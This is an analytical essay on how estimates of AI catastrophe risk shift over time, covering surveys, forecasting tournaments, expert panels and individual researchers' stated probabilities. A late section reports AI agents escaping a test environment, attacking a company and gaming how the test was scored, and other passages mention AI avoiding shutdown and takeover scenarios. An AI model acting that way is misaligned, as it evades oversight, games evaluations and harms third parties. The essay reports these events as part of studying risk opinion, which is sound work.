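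As a field grows, it also hires people for their skills. A government institute needs staff who can test models or draft regulations, and some of them may consider catastrophe unlikely but worth preventing. A 2021 survey by Bensinger is consistent with this. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations did so on the survey's nearest equivalent question. He thought part of the difference reflected shifts in the field since 2017, but accepted that the prediction may have been wrong from the start. Nobody measured opinion in 2017, so there is no way to tell whether it changed.

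Departures can lower the average as well. MIRI, the most worried group in the 2021 survey, closed its technical research in 2024 and continued as an advocacy organisation. A later survey of technical researchers would therefore miss people who had given some of the highest estimates, whether or not they had changed their minds. The Future of Humanity Institute closed the same year, so nobody could repeat Bensinger's survey with the same list of employers.

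A new threat model can change who works in the field. At the 2026 summit, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources for AI-enabled human takeover, the broader category that includes AI-enabled coups, and respondents overall slightly preferred spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. If funders follow that advice, organisations will hire experts on constitutions and military command, who may give takeover by misaligned AI a low probability. The average estimate would then change because of the new scenario, even though no existing member had revised an estimate. An analysis that removed the effect of changing membership would also remove this part of the scenario's influence.

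But the summit answers are weak evidence about the wider field. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had recommended memos promoting the human-takeover agenda before asking attendees about it. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that others would have thought about these questions long before. Recording when each person answered and what they had read by then would have shown how many answered before reading the memos.

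### How to separate the two effects

The simplest improvement would be to ask respondents when they started working on AI safety, what they did before, and where they work now. Organisers could then compare the answers of, say, people who joined before 2022 in each survey. In the example with 200 newcomers, this would show the rise from 40% to 45% that the overall average concealed. It would not fully remove the composition effect, because people also leave. If the least worried early members drop out between surveys, the mean for the rest goes up even if their answers stay the same.

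Surveying the original respondents again would solve this problem, provided that the organisers also reach the people who have left. For example, a hundred researchers might all give an estimate of 40%. Twenty of them then read about a new scenario, raise their estimates to 70%, and leave research to campaign for a ban on advanced AI. If the follow-up included only working researchers, all eighty would still say 40%, and the organisers would conclude that the scenario had no effect, even though the mean for the original hundred had risen to 46%.

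An analyst can re-weight existing surveys without new interviews by keeping each group's share constant across them, as in the calculation that reduced MIRI's share to one in 43. Choosing the right shares is difficult because even the number of people in the field is uncertain. The method also assumes that each group's respondents represent the rest of the group. With five people from MIRI, one unusual answer could have moved that group's mean by ten points or more.

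Researchers' impressions of how opinion in their field has changed are a poor substitute for data. Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers what they believed and what they thought the community believed. Most did not expect AI with human-level general abilities within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. People who misjudge current opinion this badly probably cannot say reliably how it has changed since they joined.

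The public data allow only part of this analysis, because they include risk estimates for one group of people and dates of entry for another. Bensinger published a spreadsheet with each person's answers, employer and type of work, so anyone can re-weight his results by employer or compare technical researchers with strategists. But the spreadsheet does not include year of entry, and because he removed the names, only he could match the answers to a follow-up. The raw data from Berg and colleagues do include how long people have been involved, so an analyst could check whether newcomers expect powerful AI sooner than veterans do. However, Berg and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with statements about AI, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

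## Forecasting tournaments and repeated expert panels

Organisers of forecasting tournaments and expert panels know who gave each answer and can ask the same people again, so changes in membership matter less. They date every answer and usually ask for written reasons, so anyone with access to the records could see when a participant's estimate changed and whether she mentioned a new threat model. No other source comes closer to the data needed for a before-and-after comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute has run several of the largest projects, recruiting both experts and superforecasters, who are people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments.

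### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022 the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants answered 59 questions about long-run threats, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated in separate groups, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate and another revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

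Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the problem that nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction. The Institute offered prizes for persuasive written reasons and for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters and scored higher for closer predictions. This gave them a reason to study each other's views, but their own estimates for 2100 did not affect the score.

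The table gives the final medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
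| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Months of argument did little to close these gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

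The debates exposed superforecasters to many accounts of how AI could kill people. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Institute, lists mechanisms the teams discussed, including nanobots, bioweapons, attacks on supply chains, and AI systems that fight each other for resources, with humans as collateral damage. Some of these were probably new to some superforecasters. If hearing of a new mechanism usually raised people's estimates a lot, the superforecasters should have moved towards the experts. But the teams also wrote down counterarguments, such as that it would be hard to kill the millions of people who live in remote places. In AI Impacts' polls, people who saw counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them, so counterarguments may also have offset the effect of the new mechanisms here.

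Participants may also have absorbed less of the debate than its length suggests. In the comments on the announcement, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. A reader of the full report pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody will check their forecasts for decades.

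The experts probably had less to learn about the threat models than the superforecasters did. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and members of that movement do much of the work on AI risk. The experts' higher estimates could reflect greater knowledge of the threat models or the tendency of people who worry about AI to join the movement.

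The superforecasters' low estimates appear to depend partly on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The same people's median for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225%, so Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI's arrival more than quadrupled their estimate. The comparison is unreliable, however, because the later question asked about human extinction without naming a cause. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%. Someone who read the later question as covering any cause could have answered 1% again without thinking that AGI's arrival made any difference.

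Short-run accuracy has not shown which group is closer to the truth, partly because participants with very different views of AI risk largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and beliefs about existential risk. Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% overall and 0.24% in the top fifth by reciprocal score, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small social group who know each other's opinions.

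### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, to find out why arguments had changed so few minds. The concerned group were experts, and the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 as much as possible.

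The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each median changed by about a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group accounted for almost all of the movement in percentage points. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project, so even this small convergence may have had other causes.

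One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by about one point on average. This method works only for developments that people can already describe, because a sceptic cannot say in advance how she would respond to a threat model that nobody has proposed.

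The groups were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Many sceptics evidently accepted that AI could go badly wrong but doubted that it would end humanity this century. The Institute thinks that much of the remaining disagreement comes from broader differences in worldview, such as how quickly the world usually changes and how much evidence an unprecedented claim requires.

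The definition of existential catastrophe excluded some futures in which AI takes control and many people survive. As a check, the organisers also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure was about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe, which had risen by only a fifth over two months of discussion.

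### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In the summer of 2025, 277 experts answered its second set of questions. They were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part.

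*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. With this much disagreement, a change in who responds could greatly shift the overall results, so it helps that the Institute can identify the people who answered in two different waves.

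The Forecasting Research Institute's panel first repeated a question in the spring of 2026, having asked it the previous summer. Panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individuals' answers changed more, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

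The repeated question asked how important AI would be, whether good or bad, so the answers are weak evidence about catastrophe risk. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered a question about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate estimates under slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress by 2030, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' medians with those from the 2022 tournament, which used the same threshold.

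| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, no assumption about progress | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the 2022 figure is higher than either 2026 figure, even though the 2022 experts must have allowed for slow progress as well as rapid. This is more likely because the two groups contain different kinds of people than because experts have become less worried. The tournament's figure comes from 30 AI specialists who had volunteered for months of debate about human extinction, while the panel includes many economists and policy researchers.

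Asking about slow and rapid progress separately limits how much changes in expected timing affect later comparisons. If the Institute repeats its question in 2027 and the estimate for the rapid scenario has risen, a shift toward earlier timelines will be a much less likely explanation.

To combine the two estimates into one overall figure, a panellist would need to say how likely each scenario is. The answers to an earlier question about scenarios do not provide this, because panellists predicted what share of their fellow panellists would choose each one. A panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance might expect only 10% of her colleagues to choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

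In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Someone who learned of a new threat model could therefore raise her estimate of the probability of a smaller disaster but not of a larger one, because she expects governments to respond to the smaller disaster in time to prevent the larger one.

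The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's next wave, which covered the possible benefits of AI. Under rapid progress, these included a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Asking a random half of the panel about these benefits before the catastrophe question would have tested the unpacking effect for good outcomes.

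### The lower threshold in the Delphi study

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues produced much higher probabilities of "catastrophic" harm, partly because a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count. The University of Queensland (2026) lists a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as a further example. The Institute's threshold for the LEAP panel is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, so a disaster could kill hundreds of times as many people as the Delphi threshold requires and still not count as a catastrophe.

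LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, which allows a closer comparison with the Delphi study. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if such an event happened, it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts' mean estimate for dangerous AI capabilities alone was higher, at 21.5% by 2030, even though they set a much higher threshold for deaths.

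Some of this difference may come from comparing a mean with medians, and some from the harms to society that the Delphi study counted, such as an authoritarian takeover. Its respondents also assumed no extra efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues found that the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm fell from 18 to five under "pragmatic mitigations". An expert who comes to expect better regulation could therefore lower her estimate by more than a new threat model would raise it.

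### Metaculus and the dates of new threat models

Metaculus, a website where anyone can publish and revise forecasts, could in principle provide a continuous record of risk estimates. Its questions can stay open for years, so if a threat model were named in that time, there would be forecasts from before and after. Hadshar quotes two Metaculus figures for 2100 that can be compared with the tournament's. They were 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 10% and 1.9% for extinction. Both lie between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts.

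Two figures from about the same time cannot show a change, and even the full curves would be affected by changes in who was forecasting, because people can join a question or lose interest in it at any time. Old forecasts may also remain on the site after the forecasters have changed their minds. Individual forecasting histories would be more useful, because they would show who revised their forecasts in the weeks after a threat model appeared. Researchers would still have to find out whether those forecasters had read about it.

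None of the projects described here is known to have recorded answers immediately before and after a specific threat model was named. The 2022 tournament ran while the term "goal misgeneralization" was still becoming established, but the published results do not record which participants encountered it or when. LEAP began in the summer of 2025, a few months after gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups were named, and the Delphi study followed late that year.

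The tournament's participants gave their estimates before those two scenarios were named, so the Institute could ask them again. But the original questions covered only mass death, which neither scenario requires, so even a superforecaster who found both convincing might not change her answers.

One of LEAP's 2026 questions is better suited to studying concern about coups. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The Institute has no forecasts on this question from before researchers began studying coups by AI, but it now has a baseline for the next account of how AI could undermine democracy. It could also search the panellists' written reasons, which already totalled 1.7 million words by late 2025, for the first mention of each scenario.

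### The movement test

When researchers have many repeated forecasts, they can check whether people change their minds more than their evidence justifies. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test that does not require knowing what the evidence was. It compares two quantities. The first is movement, the sum of the squared changes in an estimate. The second is the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p) for an estimate of p. This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly, the two must be equal on average:

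E[Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)],

where E means the expected value, p₀ is the first estimate and p_T the last. The idea is that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, also become more certain.

If a forecaster's estimate goes from 10% to 15% and back to 10%, her movement is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. Her uncertainty is 0.09 at both the beginning and the end, so it has not fallen. A forecaster who updates perfectly can still follow this path.

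Suppose a forecaster expects results from two studies of AI safety. The first has a one-in-three chance of ruling out catastrophe, and would otherwise raise her estimate to 15%. In that case, the second would either lower it to 10% or raise it to 20%, with equal probability. Her final estimate is therefore equally likely to be 0%, 10% or 20%.

| Path | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
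| 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 10%, 15%, 10% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10%, 15%, 20% | 0.005 | −0.070 |
| Average | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Only the averages are equal. The middle path happens a third of the time. On the last path, the forecaster ends up less certain than she began, even though she has made no mistake.

A single forecaster's series of estimates is evidence of incorrect updating only if its total movement, the sum of the squared changes, is extremely large. Augenblick and Rabin show that a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5. By the same reasoning, the limit for a forecaster who starts at 10% is 1.8. That forecaster would have to go from 10% to 15% and back 360 times to reach it.

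More data makes the test much stronger, but AI risk estimates would still be hard to test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only when total movement is at least 3. A change of five percentage points adds 0.0025, so researchers would need 1,200 such changes to reach that total. The forecasts should also cover many separate events. If a thousand people forecast the same AI catastrophe, one run of alarming news could push them all in the same direction, so their answers would be much less informative than forecasts about a thousand unrelated events.

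Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Overreaction to ordinary news could produce a similar excess in AI forecasts, even without new threat models.

The test also depends on a fixed set of possibilities. Its central assumption is that today's estimate equals the average of the estimates a person might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. In the example of the two studies, the forecaster knew every possible result and how she would respond to each. Her average could not have accounted for a threat model she had never imagined.

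When the forecaster in the earlier example learned of a wholly new scenario and gave it 5%, her total risk rose from 10% to 14.5%. Her movement was 0.045², or about 0.002, and her uncertainty increased by about 0.034. Her excess on the test would be 0.036, even though she had followed the ratio rule exactly. Every upward revision below 50% adds to the excess, so a forecaster who learned of several plausible new scenarios could fail the test without making an unreasonable revision.

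Failing the test could also mean that the forecaster had left too little room for scenarios she had not imagined, or had overreacted to arguments about those she already knew. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which revisions followed the discovery of a new scenario and which followed ordinary evidence.

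## Probabilities stated in public by named people

People who publicly estimate the risk often give their reasons, so their statements might show whether a revision followed a new scenario or ordinary evidence. The table covers five people with at least two dated statements each: Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic; Paul Christiano; Toby Ord; Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

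| Person and date | Probability | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Reason given for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | – |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Above 10% | The same | 2070 | None | None with the figure |
| Christiano, 2019 | 10% | Share of the future's value lost through failure to align AI | None | None | – |
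| Christiano, April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | None | None | None |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists (implied) | None |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None | Rapid acceleration in capabilities |
| Ord, 2020 (book) | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | None | – |
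| Ord, 2020 (elsewhere) | 20% | Humanity does not survive in charge of its future | None | Something more intelligent than humans exists this century | None |
| Hinton, June 2024 | 10–20% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not reported | None | – |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | None |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | – |
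| Amodei, 2026 | No number | "Real danger" is closer than in 2023 | None | None | None |

Only Carlsmith gave two numbers for the same outcome and the same deadline.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have come true. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists his original figures:

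- 65%: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation.
- 80%: there are strong incentives to build them.
- 40%: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy.
- 65%: some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth.
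- 40%: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- 95%: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

The product of the six probabilities is 5.1%. Carlsmith gave no reason in the paper's abstract for raising his estimate to above 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first two steps, the other four would have multiplied to only 9.9%. If he used the same model, he must therefore have raised at least one of the later probabilities, which concern how hard safe systems are to build and how far a failure would spread. Faster progress in AI could have changed his mind about those later steps, but its effect on the first two alone cannot explain the increase.

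A new threat model is an unlikely explanation, because the six steps describe a single scenario. Someone who used them to estimate risk could be convinced that AI-enabled coups are a threat and still have no step that accounts for them.

In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith discussed how far people should be able to predict changes in their own estimates. Nobody should think her estimate is more than 50% likely to double later. If she gave 5% and thought she had a 60% chance of reaching 10%, her average future estimate would be at least 6%, so she should already say at least 6%. An increase can still be more likely than a decrease. On Carlsmith's original figures, the first two steps had a 52% chance of both coming true, which would raise the estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%, and a 48% chance of at least one failing, which would lower it to zero. Someone with this view should expect to become more worried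 as AI improves, even if she has judged the danger correctly.

Carlsmith also described a less rational kind of increase. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he used the new ones. He now gives less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical of catastrophe than his explicit reasoning. If this contributed to the 2022 increase, he was partly reacting to seeing progress he had already expected, rather than to a new threat model or unexpected progress. This resembles the unpacking effect, except that Carlsmith considers the more vivid picture the more accurate one.

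The form of his calculation may also have affected the result, since multiplying many steps can give too low an answer if people assign a moderate probability to each one out of caution. In the comments on his 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that this was a real question but replied that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things must be true at once. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, gives some weight to both arguments but leans towards the view that an AI catastrophe does require several things to go wrong. The method can still give a high answer. Nate Soares used the same six steps and got 77%, which requires an average probability of about 96% per step.

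The forecaster Peter Wildeford made his estimate by adding up scenarios. In a breakdown that AI Impacts published in 2023, he gave 13% to a rogue AI system taking sole control of the world and 4% to a group of people using AI to take over and leaving others alive. The second scenario is very like an AI-enabled coup, and he included it about two years before that name existed. A later paper on coups could have given him evidence, but hardly a new possibility. He gave existential risk from unknown causes 0.05%, about a five-hundredth of the total on his list. By contrast, the median respondent to the 2020 scenario survey gave "other scenarios" a fifth of the risk from AI alone.

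### Christiano's several estimates

Christiano's figures differ mainly because they answer different questions. The 10% from 2019, like his later remark on AXRP, measures how much worse the future is in expectation. In April 2023 he published a breakdown:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not, but smarter ones built by AI later do | 7% |
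| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way in a period of rapid change | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, the sum of the 9% in the table and 11% for deaths in a takeover. His estimates from that day could therefore be quoted as 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the outcome.

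Around the same time, he gave a podcast interview that TechRadar covered in *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*. He put AI takeover at "something like a 10-20% chance", and said that the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be closer to 50/50. The headline used the 50%. It is not valid to infer a fivefold increase by comparing that figure with the 10% from 2019, or to infer no change by comparing the podcast's 10–20% with the 10–20% from AXRP in 2021.

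Christiano warned against reading much into such differences. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having considered any new evidence. He said only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his day job, and he advised against deferring even to that estimate.

The last row of Christiano's breakdown includes permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. It could already have included an AI-enabled coup that ended in a lasting dictatorship, so he would not have needed to raise his 46% estimate when others named that scenario in 2025.

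He made his September 2026 statement as he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control* quotes him as seeing "a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration in AI capabilities leads to" catastrophic loss of control very soon. In the 2023 podcast he had expected a more gradual transformation than Eliezer Yudkowsky did, so he may have changed his mind about speed. But "meaningful" could mean 2% or 20%, so we can't tell whether his estimate of the total risk has gone up.

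### Different horizons and conditions

Ord's two figures from 2020 are consistent, and neither is a revision of the other. If there is a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humans appears this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, the risk from that route is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

Time limits need a different conversion. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over t years becomes

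1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

over T years. A 10% risk over ten years is therefore 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty. The table converts several statements to a common period of ten years.

| Statement | Original period | Implied risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: 10% | 100 years | 1.0% |
| Carlsmith, 2021: 5% | 49 years | 1.0% |
| Carlsmith, 2022: 10% | 48 years | 2.2% |
| For comparison: 10% to 20% | 30 years | 3.5% to 7.2% |
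| Hinton, 2026: 10% | 10 years | 10% |

Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's 5% imply almost the same yearly risk because Ord's estimate covers a longer period. If Hinton's 2024 estimate of 10–20% covered about thirty years, his later estimate of 10% within ten years is an increase, assuming a constant yearly risk, even though 10% is the bottom of his earlier range.

A constant yearly risk may be unrealistic for AI, because many people expect the danger to be concentrated in the years around the arrival of very powerful systems. If Hinton thinks nearly all the risk of the next thirty years falls in the next ten, his thirty-year estimate is also about 10%, and he may not have changed his mind. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Ord and Carlsmith counted humanity's permanent loss of power as a catastrophe even if people survive, while Hinton's statement was about everyone dying.

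Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, and that 10–20% was his estimate after allowing for the opinions of others. Someone who recorded the figure above 50% in 2024 and the 10% in 2026 would conclude that he had become much less worried.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Someone who had always expected dangerous systems around 2027 could write this without changing any probability, because that date is now closer. Amodei added that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

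### The statements of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Czech site SMARTmania. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around it. The same month, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times.

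The probabilities came in September, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. In a public reply to him, Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes Hubinger's reason. He considers the extinction risk from present chatbots low, but worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. He said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

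That week Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. He mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and manipulation through conversation, and said humans had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. He also said nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

Two more figures appeared at the end of the month in video interviews collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving compared the odds to a coin toss and told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast". Neither report gives a time limit for either figure.

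In these reports, none of the five people who spoke in September, including Christiano, attributes their estimate to the July attack. Hubinger and Christiano cite the speed of progress, and Hubinger's scenario is the old intelligence explosion, which they now expect sooner. The attack may still have affected their views, but measuring that would require June estimates of the same outcome from the same people, and none are known. If Hubinger already thought the risk was above 10% in June, the attack may have changed only his willingness to discuss it in public.

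The three statements that cite 10% are also weaker evidence for that figure than three independent calculations of 10% would be. One person gave 10%, another agreed that it was not unreasonable, and a third said "at least 10%". Hinton's wording suggests that he was assessing a figure already under discussion, and 10% is one of the round numbers that people favour.

### Low estimates and apparent decreases

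Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers a catastrophe from AI less likely than one from an asteroid, and lists of estimates give his probability as below 0.01%. The same lists give the investor Marc Andreessen's as 0%. Under Bayesian updating, no evidence could raise a probability of exactly zero, so his figure probably expresses dismissal more than a calculation.

Other low estimates concern narrower events. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated a 2% chance that the current race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. In 2020 James Fodor estimated a 0.05% chance that unaligned AI would establish permanent dominance over humanity. Either could coherently assign a higher probability to AI catastrophe of any kind.

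In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, using a new argument about an old scenario. When the probabilities of the steps are uncertain across several orders of magnitude, a few very dangerous possibilities can dominate the average, even if the risk is low in most cases. For example, if nine equally plausible models give a 1% risk and a tenth gives 50%, the average is 5.9%. Distinguishing the typical value from the average is useful, but a person who cannot tell which model is right should still use 5.9% as her probability, so a low typical value does not refute a higher estimate obtained by averaging.

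Among people who work on AI safety, several appear to have lowered their estimates. The table uses figures that AI Impacts collected.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | 2014: 33–50% that humanity does not survive, in the context of superintelligence | 2020: 5–30% that human-level AI could threaten humanity's survival or permanently limit its potential |
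| Buck Shlegeris | 2020: 50% for existential risk from AI | 2023: 25% for an "AI coup" |
| Rohin Shah | 2019: 10% that AI goes badly without extra safety work by people focused on the long-term future | 2020: 5% for existential risk from AI |

None of these is a clear decrease. Armstrong's first estimate assumed that superintelligence exists. If he gave that a 60% chance, his unconditional figure in 2014 would have been 20–30%, which is within his later range. Shlegeris could think an AI coup is only one of several possible catastrophes. Shah's first figure left out some of the work that his second presumably included. In 2021 he gave a 33–70% chance of extinction if nobody tried to address the problems.

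Assumptions about safety work can change an estimate by more than any of these apparent changes. In a single 2019 conversation, Adam Gleave estimated the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without safety work, 30–40% with a typical amount and 10–20% in the best case.

Apparent increases are just as uncertain. In 2022, Katja Grace gave a 7% probability that AI would destroy the world. In 2023, she gave 19% for a bad future caused by AI agents with bad goals controlling most thinking work, which could happen without the world being destroyed.

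### Compiled lists

Most people encounter these figures in lists. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks individuals by their "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability of a very bad outcome from AI, from near certainty down to LeCun's estimate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, acknowledges that people define "doom" differently and often give no time limit, but it puts their estimates on one scale with survey averages and, for comparison, the risk from gunshot wounds and the yearly risk of a shark attack.

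In 2024 PauseAI noted on its p(doom) list that the figure from Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, referred specifically to AI takeover. By May 2026 that note was gone. PauseAI's 2026 copy still described Hinton as having "recently" called good outcomes "Kinda 50-50", after an earlier 10%, but gave no date for either remark. In the French version of the list, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, Pause IA describes the earlier 10% as a figure for catastrophic existential risk, but the English entry doesn't include that definition.

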